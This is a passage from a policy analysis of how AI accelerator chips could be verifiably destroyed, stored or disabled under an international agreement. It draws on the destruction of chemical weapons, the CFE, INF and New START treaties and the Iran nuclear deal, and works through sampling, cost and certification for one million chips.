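The second treatment is needed because the Convention requires destruction to be "essentially" irreversible. Neutralising mustard agent, which blisters skin and lungs, produces mainly thiodiglycol, which a weapons programme could turn back into mustard. The OPCW therefore requires further treatment of such liquids. At the plant in Pueblo, Colorado, microbes broke the liquid down to brine. Cutting intact dies from their circuit boards would similarly leave destruction incomplete.

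The CFE Treaty listed the required cuts, so an inspector needed little more than the list and a tape measure. A chemical weapons inspector has to know whether a given furnace destroys a given agent at a given temperature. The Convention leaves these details to a separate plan for each plant, which takes longer to set up but is easier to adapt. In 2011, X-rays at Blue Grass in Kentucky confirmed that the mustard in many shells had solidified and would be hard to drain. The United States switched those shells to a heated detonation chamber without having to amend the treaty.

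A rule that specifies the result of destruction works for chemicals because a laboratory can measure how much agent is left in a liquid. No instrument measures how repairable a broken chip is, so an agreement on chips would need a substitute measure such as fragment size. But it could adopt the Convention's practice of having a plan for each plant, and use it for states that wanted to use a method outside the standard list.

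### How inspectors check a plant

Before a destruction plant opens, its owner must give the OPCW engineering drawings, operating manuals, environmental permits, and the flow rates, temperatures and pressures of the process. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets the timetable. OPCW staff send the host a draft inspection plan at least 270 days before destruction starts and visit the plant at least 240 days before. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, should finish reviewing the agreed plan 180 days before. Inspectors must have access at least 60 days before destruction starts, so they can check their equipment and carry out a final engineering review.

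The timetable sometimes slipped. At Maradykovsky in Russia, inspectors were already monitoring destruction when the two sides finished negotiating the plan and sent it to the Council in April 2007 (OPCW, 2007).

Under the OPCW's *Article IV*, a state that has declared its weapons may move them only to a destruction plant. Inspectors first count the weapons in storage and can return at 48 hours' notice. The U.S. Army's *BGCA treaty office keeps nation in compliance* describes teams of about five people who put on protective gear, counted the weapons in each Blue Grass bunker and compared the totals with a database and shipping papers. The teams usually came once a year, or twice a year while the destruction plant was running.

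Inspectors could also put a tamper-evident tag on a weapon in storage and have it sampled later, when the crew at the plant opened it. This let them test the contents without opening a shell full of mustard agent in a bunker. Inspectors of AI chips could do the same by sealing tags onto a random sample in the warehouse and running those chips just before they are shredded. If all the tagged chips worked, the inspectors would know that few of the others had been broken when they chose the sample. But the host would know which chips had tags, so it could still swap the rest.

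The host must notify the inspectors at the plant in writing at least four hours before each shipment leaves the storage facility, listing the types and quantities of weapons and any tagged items. Inspectors check the shipment when it arrives. They then have the right to follow the weapons through the temporary holding area and the destruction process, and to check the end product and the damage to the metal parts.

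At Pueblo, robots removed the explosives from each shell, and the crew then washed out the mustard agent and neutralised it. The liquid could go on to the microbes only after analysis confirmed that the neutralisation had worked. The crew heated the empty shells to 1,000 °F (about 540 °C) for 15 minutes before sending the metal for recycling. Explosive charges from the boxed munitions went to a plant in Alabama, which destroyed them, also under OPCW verification. Inspectors could therefore compare the number of shells that left the store with the number that came out of the furnace, and both with the records for the agent in between.

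The OPCW's *Agreed Detailed Plan for the Verification of the Destruction of Chemical Weapons* (2024) covers three drums of chemicals that Germany had declared as abandoned by another state and planned to burn at Munster. Inspectors could watch the transfer and burning in person or through the plant's own cameras. They could also examine weighing data, flow-meter records and calibration records, and ask for samples of the slag, which German staff would take while the inspectors watched. After the destruction, the OPCW would issue a letter confirming it.

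The plan gives a total weight of 313.7 kilograms, but the weights it lists for the three drums add up to 286.7 kilograms. This may be a typing error, and the plan requires inspectors to reconcile any discrepancies they find. Weight alone is also a poor measure. One drum is listed at 95.1 kilograms with a mustard concentration of 2.5%, so if that weight refers to everything in the drum, it held about 2.4 kilograms of mustard.

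Munster had so little to burn that the OPCW expected no more than two inspections there, of up to five days each. The large American plants typically had five inspectors on site (Gardner, 2021, *DTRA Accomplishes Chemical Weapons Treaty Mission during COVID-19 Pandemic*). During the pandemic each site had four, who worked the day shift and watched the night shift remotely. This arrangement kept destruction going while New START inspections were stopped.

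Remote monitoring would be riskier for chips than for chemical weapons. A worker who wanted to steal mustard agent from a running plant would need protective equipment and a sealed container, whereas an accelerator package fits in a pocket. If inspectors could not be present at night, it would probably be better to lock up the chips and stop the shredder until morning.

### Seventy-two thousand tonnes, sixteen years late

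By 7 July 2023, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons (OPCW, 2023). Russia had declared the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and the United States had declared 27,770 tonnes. The total covers only what states declared, and Syria's declaration was incomplete.

The Convention set staged deadlines for destroying the most dangerous category of chemical weapons, which includes mustard and nerve agents. Each state had to destroy 1% of its stock by April 2000, 20% by April 2002, 45% by April 2004 and all of it by 29 April 2007. The schedule started slowly partly so that states could gain experience before handling large quantities. A deal to destroy 200,000 chips could likewise begin with 2,000, followed by an agreed pause to fix any problems.

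No state with a declared stockpile met the 2007 deadline. Albania, which had only about 16 tonnes, came closest, finishing that July. Largely because it was short of money, Russia did not start up its first destruction plant until December 2002, more than two years after it should have destroyed 1% of its stockpile. The United States had destroyed just over 27% of its original stockpile by March 2004, a month before the 45% deadline, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

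The Convention let the parties extend the final deadline by up to five years, to April 2012. Russia, the United States and Libya all missed the extended deadline. In December 2011, the member states had decided that all three should invite the Council's chair, the OPCW's director-general and a delegation to inspect their progress. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition, at Blue Grass, on 7 July 2023, and inspectors confirmed on 9 August that the store there was empty, as the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention inspection a success* reports.

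The American cost estimates went wrong in much the same way as the schedule:

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | 1994 |
| 1990 | Over $3.4 billion | After 1997 |
| 1995 | $11.9 billion | 2004 |
| 2019 | About $36 billion | End of 2022 |

The first three rows come from GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990) and *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (1995). The last row comes from the OPCW's *Report by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2019), which describes a delegation's visit to Pueblo. Consumer prices more than doubled between 1985 and 2019, but that explains only a small part of the increase. The 2019 figure leaves out the cost of storing the weapons and preparing nearby towns for an accident.

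### Why it took so long

The most persistent of the several causes the auditors found was local disagreement over how to destroy the weapons. GAO (1997) concluded that cost and schedule depended largely on whether states and communities accepted the proposed method. The Army repeatedly underestimated how long environmental permits would take. Strong opposition in some states had already slowed the programme by 1990.

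At Johnston Island in the Pacific, unreliable equipment and long maintenance stops kept destruction rates below what the Army had expected, according to GAO's *Issues Affecting Program Cost Schedule and Performance*. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2004) also reports accidents during operations, concerns about emergency preparedness and unfunded requirements.

At Blue Grass, little of the delay came from the destruction itself. In 1996 Congress ordered the Defense Department to look for alternatives to incineration there and at Pueblo. The department chose a method for Blue Grass in early 2003, but the main plant did not start until January 2020, according to the U.S. Army's *Contracting teams pave the way to a safer nation*. Destroying the weapons then took three and a half years, compared with over 23 years to choose a method and design and build the plant.

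Pueblo had 780,000 mustard munitions. Its main plant started destroying about 125 a day in September 2016 and had reached about 300 a day by the spring of 2019, when roughly 665,000 were left. At that pace it would have finished in 2025, but it finished in June 2023, which implies an average of about 430 a day after the spring of 2019. The operators had improved the process and added three detonation chambers.

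These last two sites also cost much more per tonne. The first seven destroyed 24,924 tonnes for $24 billion, or a little under $1 million a tonne. Pueblo and Blue Grass were expected in 2019 to cost $11.5 billion together for about 2,850 tonnes, or roughly $4 million a tonne. Inflation and new technology account for some of the difference, but each site also needed its own plant, however little it had to destroy.

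Almost none of this should apply to chips. Recyclers already run shredders, and the same machines will work at other sites. Nobody would have to invent a process or convince nearby residents that nerve agent will not escape. Shredder dust and smelter fumes need filters and permits, but the industry knows how to handle them.

Cloud companies could also delay destruction by suing over compensation if a government ordered them to give up accelerators they had leased to customers or pledged to lenders. Like the American permits, such a lawsuit could be genuine and still look like stalling to a rival. OPCW members tolerated the long American delay partly because the United States kept inviting them to visit and spending money on destruction. Its chemical weapons also had little military use by then. American officials told the 2019 delegation that the country no longer had delivery systems made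 specifically for them.

### Closing the weapons factories

The Convention also required states to shut down every plant that had made chemical weapons since 1946 and then destroy or convert it. Fourteen states declared 97 such plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23.

Before destroying a chemical weapons production facility, a state had to close it. According to the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, this meant disconnecting the production equipment, fitting blank plates on pipes so that nobody could add chemicals, and cutting off the roads and railways for heavy transport. Inspectors installed seals that would reveal any restart and could visit each plant up to four times a year. The state then had to demolish the buildings and destroy the equipment.

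A state could temporarily convert a weapons factory into a destruction plant only if restarting weapons production there would take at least as long as at a closed factory under maintenance. This rule limits breakout through a comparison that engineers can check. A chip agreement could similarly require that restarting an idle packaging plant take at least, say, six months.

A state needed the member states' approval to convert a factory permanently to civilian use. It had to destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguished the buildings from ordinary ones. The converted plant could not make the most dangerous chemicals or their main ingredients. For ten years afterwards, inspectors could enter at any time, see everything and take samples. The Council would then decide what checks should continue.

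Conversion on these terms would be hard to copy for chips, because an accelerator factory has very little specialised equipment to destroy. The same machines print circuits for accelerators and phone processors, so removing the machines that only accelerators need would leave the plant nearly as capable as before. A converted factory would be an ordinary chip factory whose owner had promised to make other products, and inspectors would have to keep checking what it made.

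The Convention's rules for the ordinary chemical industry, which uses some of the same ingredients as weapons makers, are a closer parallel. Inspectors visit civilian plants to check that they are not making weapons, and these inspections have no end date. A US Commerce Department official told the 2019 delegation that there had been 300 such inspections in the United States.

### What changes when the items are chips

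Chemical agent is measured in bulk, and every measurement has some error. Pueblo held roughly 2,370 tonnes of mustard, so a 1% error in a flow meter would amount to about 24 tonnes, the contents of some 7,800 shells. Counting the shells reduces this problem, but after a crew has drained them into a tank, inspectors must rely on measurements. A batch of 200,000 chips can be counted exactly, which makes the accounting easier and small thefts more visible.

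Chemical agents, however, are easier to identify than working accelerators. A laboratory can determine what is in a well-mixed tank from a small sample, but inspectors need a large random sample of accelerators because testing one does not show whether the next one works.

The danger of chemical weapons explains most of what the United States spent on destroying them. Pueblo had 1,527 workers in 2019, plus 428 at the neighbouring storage depot, and a plant cost about $1 million a day to run. Destroying chips would take far fewer people and much less money. But the danger also gave the United States a strong reason to finish, because storing leaking shells in guarded bunkers put neighbours at risk and cost money every year. A crate of accelerators can sit in a warehouse indefinitely without anyone nearby asking the government to get rid of it, and it is much safer to hide than nerve agent.

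The difference in value is probably the most important, and it makes verified destruction harder for chips. Nobody wanted to buy old mustard shells, so their owners lost nothing of value by destroying them, and every day of delay cost them money. By contrast, 200,000 H100s would be worth $6.8 billion at their release price. If each one rented for $2 an hour, a plausible but assumed figure, the owner would earn $9.6 million for every day of delay.

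An agreement on chips would have to enforce deadlines more strictly than the Convention did. The American shells were as useless in 2023 as in 2007, so the 16-year delay did little harm to other countries' security. A state that delayed shredding its accelerators by even three years could use them for most of their working lives and then hand over equipment it was about to scrap anyway.

The Convention's rule against moving declared weapons anywhere except to a destruction plant suggests a remedy. Chips due for destruction could be switched off and sealed as soon as inspectors had counted them. The owner would then earn nothing by delaying and would have to pay for storage, as owners of chemical weapons did. But each state would lose the use of its chips before seeing its rival destroy any, so both would have to seal theirs on the same day.

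## A worked example: destroying one million accelerators

Suppose the United States and China have sealed their surplus accelerators on the same day, and each now has a year to destroy one million of them. No government has proposed this, and the numbers are only illustrative. With 250 working days, each country has to destroy 4,000 chips a day. If they are all H100s in the usual eight-chip servers, that means 500 servers a day.

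If the United States and China each destroyed a million H100s, the United States would lose about 7% of its estimated computing power and China would lose more than half. Negotiators would probably prefer equal percentages, but this example uses a round million to keep the arithmetic simple.

### How many chips to test

A dummy here means anything other than a working accelerator of the declared model, including a dead chip. As with the random checks on data traffic described earlier, if a share *f* of the chips are dummies, *n* random tests all come up clean with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one dummy is therefore:

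1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, inspectors need *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) tests, rounded up.

| Share of dummies | Dummies in a million | Tests for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

Each dummy may stand in for a real chip that the state has kept. If 299 tests find no dummies, the state could still have kept almost 10,000 real chips. After 2,995 clean tests, the figure is almost 1,000. The true number could be higher, because a state that substituted exactly 1,000 dummies would still have a one in 20 chance of passing all 2,995 tests.

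A thousand chips would make little difference under an agreement that lets a country keep millions, but they could matter under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in 29 days and 10,000 would reach it in three.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from this kind of question when it checks nuclear material. It sets the amount of material that would matter and works out how many items a state would have to tamper with to obtain that much. The sample size is *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), where *N* is the number of items, *D* the number of defective ones and β the accepted chance of missing them all. With a million chips and β at 5%, this gives 300 tests for 10,000 dummies and 2,992 for 1,000, almost the same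 as in the table. The formula is an approximation, but Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, show that the exact method saves at most three tests.

The IAEA commonly aims for a detection chance of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case. At 20%, chip inspectors looking for 1,000 dummies would need only 224 tests. That chance of being caught might deter a state that fears exposure, but a rival would learn little about how many chips had been destroyed.

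These figures assume that the test detects every dummy. If it detected only half, inspectors would need 5,990 tests instead of 2,995. If a dummy could always pass, more testing would not find it.

Some genuine chips will also fail the test. If one in a thousand breaks in transit, 3,000 tests will find about three failures on average, with only a 5% chance of finding none. The parties therefore can't treat a single failure as proof of cheating. Inspectors could open the failed chip to check whether it contains the right dies, refuse credit for it and test more chips, much as the IAEA follows up with more sampling when it finds a defect. If the parties allow one failure, they need about 4,700 tests to rule out a 0.1% share of dummies with 95% confidence.

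### Drawing the sample

The host must not choose the sample, since it would choose good chips. If it learned which serial numbers the inspectors had chosen while the chips were still in a warehouse, it could make sure that those chips worked and put the dummies elsewhere. Inspectors should therefore draw the numbers only after the container is in the test hall and the host has handed over the list of contents. They could roll dice in front of both sides, but they should not take every fifth chip, because a host that guessed the interval could put dummies in between.

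Baker suggests a different order for checks in data centers, where inspectors would name a random set of identifiers and the operator would then give them access to those chips. That works for detecting missing chips, because the operator can't produce a chip it has sent away. At the shredder, however, inspectors need to detect fakes, and any delay between choosing a chip and testing it gives the host time to swap a fake for a real one.

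The eight H100s in a server sit on one large board, so it is convenient to test them together. But a cheat could put all its 1,000 dummies on just 125 of the 125,000 boards. Testing 3,000 chips this way would cover only 375 boards, and the chance of catching a dummy would fall from 95% to 31%. The IAEA has two-stage sampling plans for items that come in containers. The simplest remedy here is to sample by board and test about 3,000 boards, or 12 a day.

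At that point inspectors might as well test everything. Suppose it takes half an hour to mount a board in a server the inspectors trust, run it for ten minutes and remove it. With 32 test positions, they could then test all 500 boards in a shift of about eight hours. Sampling would still be useful for slower checks, such as cutting a chip open and comparing its circuits with those of a known H100. If inspectors opened one chip in every thousand and found no fakes all year, they would have 95% confidence that fewer than 3,000 of the million were fakes good enough to pass the running test. The IAEA calls this kind of design "nested", with the most precise method reserved for the fewest items.

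### Sites, machines and people

Each country could use four sites, as the United States did under the INF Treaty, according to a history by the US On-Site Inspection Agency (2019). Each site would receive 1,000 chips a day on 125 boards. A packed board might weigh 50 kilograms, so a day's delivery would weigh about six tonnes and fit in one sealed container on one truck.

After the test, technicians would take each accelerator off the large board and remove its cooler, leaving the chip package on its own small board. If each of these weighs 1 kilogram and a disintegrator with a 5-millimetre screen handles 200 kilograms an hour, one machine would finish the day's 1,000 kilograms in five hours. Each site would need one such machine and a spare.

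The weight to be destroyed each day is small compared with that in past tank destruction. Under the CFE Treaty, Italian contractors destroyed 632 old American tanks at Buccino between January and November 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That single site destroyed about three tanks, or more than 120 tonnes of steel, per working day, while all four chip sites together would destroy four tonnes of accelerators a day.

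With ten inspectors at each site, four could supervise the tests, two could receive the container, two could watch the machine, and two could handle the records and the team's business. The American teams that watched the last SS-12 and SS-23 eliminations had nine or ten members. If the sites run one shift a day and lock everything up at night, 40 inspectors would be on duty in each country. Leave and travel might raise the number employed to 60.

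### What it would cost

Treaty budgets are little help in pricing such a campaign. According to GAO's *Conventional Arms Control* (1993), American officials still needed more complete data on the cost of implementing the CFE Treaty. The prices below are therefore assumptions. Each country would pay its total only once.

| Item | Quantity | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 60 | $400,000 a year each, with housing and flights | $24 million |
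| Technicians, escorts and guards | 40 per site | $125,000 a year each | $20 million |
| Buildings, cameras and test equipment | 4 sites | $5 million per site | $20 million |
| Disintegrators | 8 | $1 million each, with dust filters | $8 million |
| Transport | 1,000 truck journeys | $5,000 each, with an escort | $5 million |
| Smelting the debris | 1,000 tonnes | $1,000 a tonne, before selling the metal | $1 million |
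| **Total** | | | **$78 million** |

This works out to $78 a chip. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each, so a million of them would cost about $31 billion. Destroying them under inspection would cost about 0.25% of that.

The value of the chips therefore matters far more than any other input. Doubling the most expensive line in the table, the inspectors, adds $24 million. If the disintegrators ran at a quarter of the assumed speed, the campaign would need 12 more, costing $12 million. Halving the value of the chips reduces the owners' loss by more than $15 billion. Even old H100s worth a tenth of their 2025 price would be worth 40 times the cost of the campaign. If that cost grew as much as the American estimate for destroying chemical weapons did between 1985 and 2019, about 21-fold, it would reach $1.6 billion, still only about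 5% of the price of the chips.

Saving money is therefore a poor reason to inspect less. Halving the inspection team would save $12 million, while 1,000 chips that the inspectors missed would be worth $31 million new.

The campaign's lasting effect depends on new chip production and on how complete the declarations are. If the world adds about 29 million H100-equivalents a year, as the growth figures used earlier imply, factories would take 25 days to replace the two million chips the two countries destroy. A 5% gap in the American declaration would leave about 700,000 H100-equivalents undeclared, compared with the roughly 1,000 that might get through the tests.

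### How the workload compares with the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty is a better basis for estimating inspection labor than the CFE Treaty, for which no complete list of all states' inspections exists. In the On-Site Inspection Agency's history, an American officer who escorted Soviet inspectors recalls planning on ten days for each elimination visit. If the 129 American teams that watched the Soviet Union destroy its 1,846 missiles had ten members each and also stayed ten days, they spent 12,900 inspector-days, or about seven per missile.

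The chip campaign would take 40 inspectors 250 days, or 10,000 inspector-days in each country. That is slightly fewer than the missiles took, but spread over one year instead of three. Each chip would need far less inspection than each missile, since one inspector-day covers 100 chips. The gap narrows somewhat if launchers and other equipment are counted along with the missiles. International Information Programs, a US government information service, gives a total of 5,439 Soviet items, or about 2.4 inspector-days each.

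So two governments have already managed a staff at least this large. The pace is less familiar, because a chip inspector would have a new board every four minutes, while missile inspectors had days to sort out a doubt about one item.

### What goes on the certificate

The head of the American agency, in an account from the National Academies Press, explained that inspectors signed an elimination report only when they were completely satisfied that the host had followed the procedures. For chips, one certificate could cover one container, which gives four certificates a day and 1,000 in the year. A completed one might contain the following:

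| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Place and time | Party A, site 3, week 17, Tuesday |
| Container | Seal number; seal intact and matching its photographs; opened at 08:10 |
| Chips presented | 1,000 H100s on 125 boards, equal to 1,000 H100-equivalents; identifiers in an annex |
| Running test | 997 passed, 3 failed |
| Chip opened | One, drawn by lot after the container arrived; circuits match the reference chip |
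| Destruction | 5-millimetre screen, measured before and after; started 10:30, finished 15:40 |
| Weight | 1,003 kilograms in; 1,001 kilograms out, including dust from the filters |
| Debris | Numbers of the sealed drums and of the samples inspectors took |
| Credit | 997 chips; the party still owes 3 |
| Remarks | One board arrived with a cracked connector; both sides agreed to test it in another server |
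| Signatures | The lead inspector and the host's representative |

The list of identifiers lets the other side check that nobody claims credit for the same chip twice. If the work stops early, the certificate should also list the chips not yet destroyed, as CFE inspection reports did. At Wuensdorf, in Germany, an American team confirmed the destruction of two armoured vehicles and left the serial numbers of the other 98 items for a later team, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

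Inspectors' remarks need their own rules, because most disputes will probably concern small departures from the procedure. CFE inspectors could record a "comment", which noted something odd, or an "ambiguity", which left a question open. In 110 inspections of CFE reductions, American team leaders declared only four ambiguities, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and all four concerned whether equipment had arrived complete. In one case, in October 1992, Polish technicians at Dabrowa Gornicza presented 43 tanks already taken apart and stacked. The Americans couldn't tell whether the pieces came from tanks or from a collection of spares. The Poles replied that separate parts were easier to transport and smash. The inspectors recorded the serial numbers, watched for three days and confirmed all 43.

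A chip owner would have similar reasons to strip the boards before shipping them. The agreement should require that boards arrive whole and that technicians take them apart only after the test, so that inspectors don't have to argue about it repeatedly.

The host should keep the debris sealed until the other government accepts the certificate. In October 1993, a NATO team went to Trencin, in Slovakia, to check 50 destroyed armoured vehicles and learned that a Hungarian team had confirmed 44 of them nine days earlier. The Slovaks had already scrapped the wreckage, so the NATO team had no definite proof. The debris from a day's chips would fill only a few drums.

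### Keeping the two sides level

If the only deadline were the end of the year, one party could destroy 600,000 chips before it learned that the other had stopped at 50,000. The CFE Treaty had interim deadlines to prevent this, but they were a year apart, in November 1993, 1994 and 1995. GAO found that the former Warsaw Pact countries were able to meet the first deadline but would have to work faster to meet the next two.

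Weekly batches would keep the two sides much closer in the number of chips destroyed. Four sites working five days would destroy 20,000 chips, so a million chips would take 50 batches. Each side would complete its batch and exchange 20 certificates with the other, and neither would start the next batch until both had accepted them. If one side broke the agreement, the other would be at most 20,000 chips behind, or 2% of the total, worth about $625 million at the 2025 price.

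Under strict alternation, if checking the paperwork held up each batch by two days, the campaign would finish 100 working days late. The parties could instead let each side begin a new batch while the previous one was under review, with no more than two batches open at a time. That would double the possible lead to 40,000 chips but remove most of the waiting. They could also carry a disputed container over to the next batch, so that an argument about 1,000 chips did not hold up the other 19,000.

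The supply of chips will be uneven. The United States eliminated its intermediate-range missiles in bursts, partly because the INF Treaty required it to withdraw them in complete operational units. Data centers would probably give up their chips in bursts too, one hall at a time. A sealed store beside each site, holding two or three weeks' supply, would let the machines run steadily.

The countries' batches should match in computing power as well as in number, much as the INF Treaty set its main interim limit in warheads. Each country's batches should also contain about the same mix of models, so that the newest chips are not all left for the final weeks, when a party would have the most to gain by withdrawing.

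## Destroy, store or disable

Destroying a million H100s under inspection might cost $78 million, but the chips would cost about $31 billion to buy new. Governments would therefore consider less drastic options first. They could seal the chips in a warehouse (monitored storage), alter them so that they can do only permitted work (conversion), or add a lock that another party controls from a distance (remote disablement).

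### How much warning each option gives

Storing or disabling accelerators differs from destroying them in how long the owner would need to regain its computing power and how soon the other parties would notice. The warning those parties get is the recovery time minus the detection time.

Suppose a state needs three weeks to reinstall chips from a sealed warehouse. If a camera shows the open door the same day, its rivals have nearly three weeks to respond. If the warehouse has only seals and inspectors visit every 30 days, the state can open it the day after a visit and run the chips for eight days before anyone finds out. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. In eight days, 200,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed could do about 55 times that many.

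| Measure | What the owner must do to reverse it | Likely time | How others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Restore power | Hours or days | Cameras, power meters or the next inspection |
| Monitored storage | Break the seals and reinstall the chips | Weeks | Cameras, broken seals or missing crates |
| Conversion | Undo the alteration | Hours to years, depending on the alteration | Inspection of the converted chips |
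| Remote disablement | Obtain the code or get around the lock | Minutes with the code; unknown without it | Perhaps not at all, if the owner bypasses the lock in secret |
| Destruction | Make or buy new chips | As long as production takes | Monitoring of chip factories and sales |

Conversion methods vary the most in how easily they can be reversed. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a single server can often run a finished model on its own. A state could therefore slow the links between its servers so that they were fit mainly for running finished models. Technicians could undo this within days if the state had only fitted slower cables, but reversal might take years or prove impossible if it had blown fuses on the dies. The CFE Treaty capped tank conversions because of a related concern that converted tanks could still drive.

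Nobody can say in advance how long remote disablement would take to reverse. A lock might hold for a decade, or an engineer might find a flaw in the first week that unlocks every chip of that model. The other parties might not find out, because an unlocked chip looks the same as a locked one. Stored chips, by contrast, have to be removed crate by crate, which leaves broken seals.

### What Iran stored and what it filled with concrete

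The 2015 nuclear deal used both storage and destruction on Iran's equipment. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It had about 19,000 centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the form needed for reactor fuel or bombs. The deal let it keep about 6,100 installed. Iran moved the rest into storage at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them continuously.

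At Arak, Iran was building a reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. The 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to remove the core vessel, which would have held the fuel, and fill its openings with concrete so that nobody could use it. Iran had done both by January 2016, when the main sanctions were lifted.

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. The stored centrifuges included about 1,000 IR-2m machines, which enrich uranium several times as fast as Iran's basic model. Iran brought these back into use and was running them in the underground plant at Natanz from late 2020. Most of the delay was Iran's choice, since reinstalling a group of centrifuges took only weeks or months.

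At first, the IAEA reported the changes as Iran made them, so other governments knew that centrifuges were coming out of storage. But Iran reduced the inspectors' access in February 2021 and removed many of their cameras in June 2022. After that, the agency could no longer keep track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Storage generally has this weakness, because a state that decides to take equipment out of storage also has a reason to restrict inspections.

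Iran never put the concrete-filled vessel back into service. It worked instead on a redesigned reactor that would produce much less plutonium, and that reactor had not started operating when Israel bombed it in June 2025. The concrete only partly explains this outcome, because Iran had a faster route to a bomb through uranium and seems to have put its effort there.

Arak also shows how a state can prepare for the destruction of its equipment. In January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had secretly bought a second set of the vessel's tubes before it filled the originals. If he was telling the truth, Iran had spare parts for another vessel when inspectors confirmed that the first was unusable. A state that expects to shred accelerators could likewise buy replacements before talks begin.

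### The bombers and missile tubes that Russia still counted

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to a combined total of 800 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Either country could meet the limit by scrapping launchers and bombers. It could also convert a bomber so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons, or a submarine's launch tube so that it could no longer launch a ballistic missile.

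The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers and 56 submarine launch tubes, four on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, and then stopped counting them. When the limits came into force in February 2018, it declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Russia replied that it could not confirm that the converted bombers and tubes were incapable of nuclear use. It also objected that the United States had relabelled four missile silos as training silos. Russia therefore put the American total at 901.

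American officials maintained that their procedures met the treaty's standard. The disagreement was largely about whether a tube with essential parts missing was "incapable" of launching a missile if a shipyard could put the parts back. The United States judged the tube by its current condition, while Russia worried about how long it would stay disabled.

The two governments discussed the problem in the treaty's joint commission but never announced a settlement. Russia repeated the complaint when it suspended its participation in 2023, and the dispute was unresolved when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

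By then Congress had already provided money to reverse some of the conversions. A law passed in July 2025 gave the Navy $62 million to convert Ohio-class tubes to carry additional missiles, and barred it from committing the money before 1 March 2026. If that sum covers all 56 tubes, it comes to about $1.1 million each. The conversions were evidently reversible, as Russia had claimed, but this does not prove that the United States broke the treaty.

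An agreement on chips could avoid this quarrel by specifying how long reversal must take. For example, it might require that restoring a converted chip take at least as long and cost at least as much as making a new one. Slower cables would fail that standard, and so would a lock on the chip unless engineers could show that nobody was likely to bypass it.

### The argument for destruction

The argument for destroying chips is that agreements may fail, and intact chips would then let the parties return more quickly to the race they were trying to stop.

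The history of arms control supports the premise that agreements may fail. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, but the United States left the Iran deal 28 months after it took effect. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's plan described below, cites a colleague's estimate that an international deal to slow AI would have about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6.7% a year. This is a judgement, not a measured rate, but few negotiators would want to assume that the risk is close to zero.

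The best objection to destruction is that demanding it might prevent an agreement, because the losses would be unequal. If both countries destroyed the same percentage of their computing power, the United States would lose about seven times as much as China. But China would probably need longer to replace its share, since its factories produce far less and export controls limit what it can buy. Each government could truthfully tell its public that it was getting the worse deal. Both might accept storage more readily because they could reverse it.

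Intact chips would speed up AI development if it resumed. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing power would make an "intelligence explosion" about five times as fast. In such an explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. On this rule, multiplying computing power by *C* multiplies the speed by about *C*^0.7.

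If the rule also holds for reductions, a process that would have taken a year would take about 19 months with half the world's chips destroyed, and five years with 90% destroyed. These rough estimates assume that nobody replaces the chips, and they suggest that a modest cut would cause only a short delay.

One argument against destroying chips is that they can do useful work while an agreement holds. A commenter on Greenblatt's post made this point after another suggested nuclear arms reduction as an analogy. Surplus warheads contribute nothing to the economy unless their uranium becomes reactor fuel, whereas even a very old GPU can still be useful. Chips also have uses in safety research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of a training method that makes AI systems reliably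 safe but needs ten times as much computing power, which developers could use if they had spare chips.

This reply is a strong objection to destruction, but it is equally strong against storage, because a chip in a sealed crate can't be used for translation or safety research either. If a million H100s could each earn $2 an hour, their owners would lose about $17.5 billion a year whether the chips were stored or destroyed. Storage preserves only what the chips are worth when the agreement ends, which might be little after ten years. Anyone who cares mainly about civilian uses should therefore prefer monitored use to both.

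Destroying accelerators prevents the parties from regaining the computing power they gave up only if they also limit production. Otherwise, factories could replace half the world's stock in about six months, and the parties would have spent billions of dollars for a few months of extra warning.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, so owners would probably claim compensation under any large scheme to destroy privately owned chips. A cap could make these claims more expensive, because scarcity would raise the market price of accelerators just as the government was buying them. Valuing the chips as of a date before the talks became public would help limit the expense. The government could also charge the companies that were allowed to keep their chips, since they would gain from the scarcity.

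The government might still have to compensate owners if it stored their chips instead of destroying them. An owner whose chips the government had sealed for ten years would still have title to them, but could reasonably argue that it had lost nearly all their value.

### Two different bets

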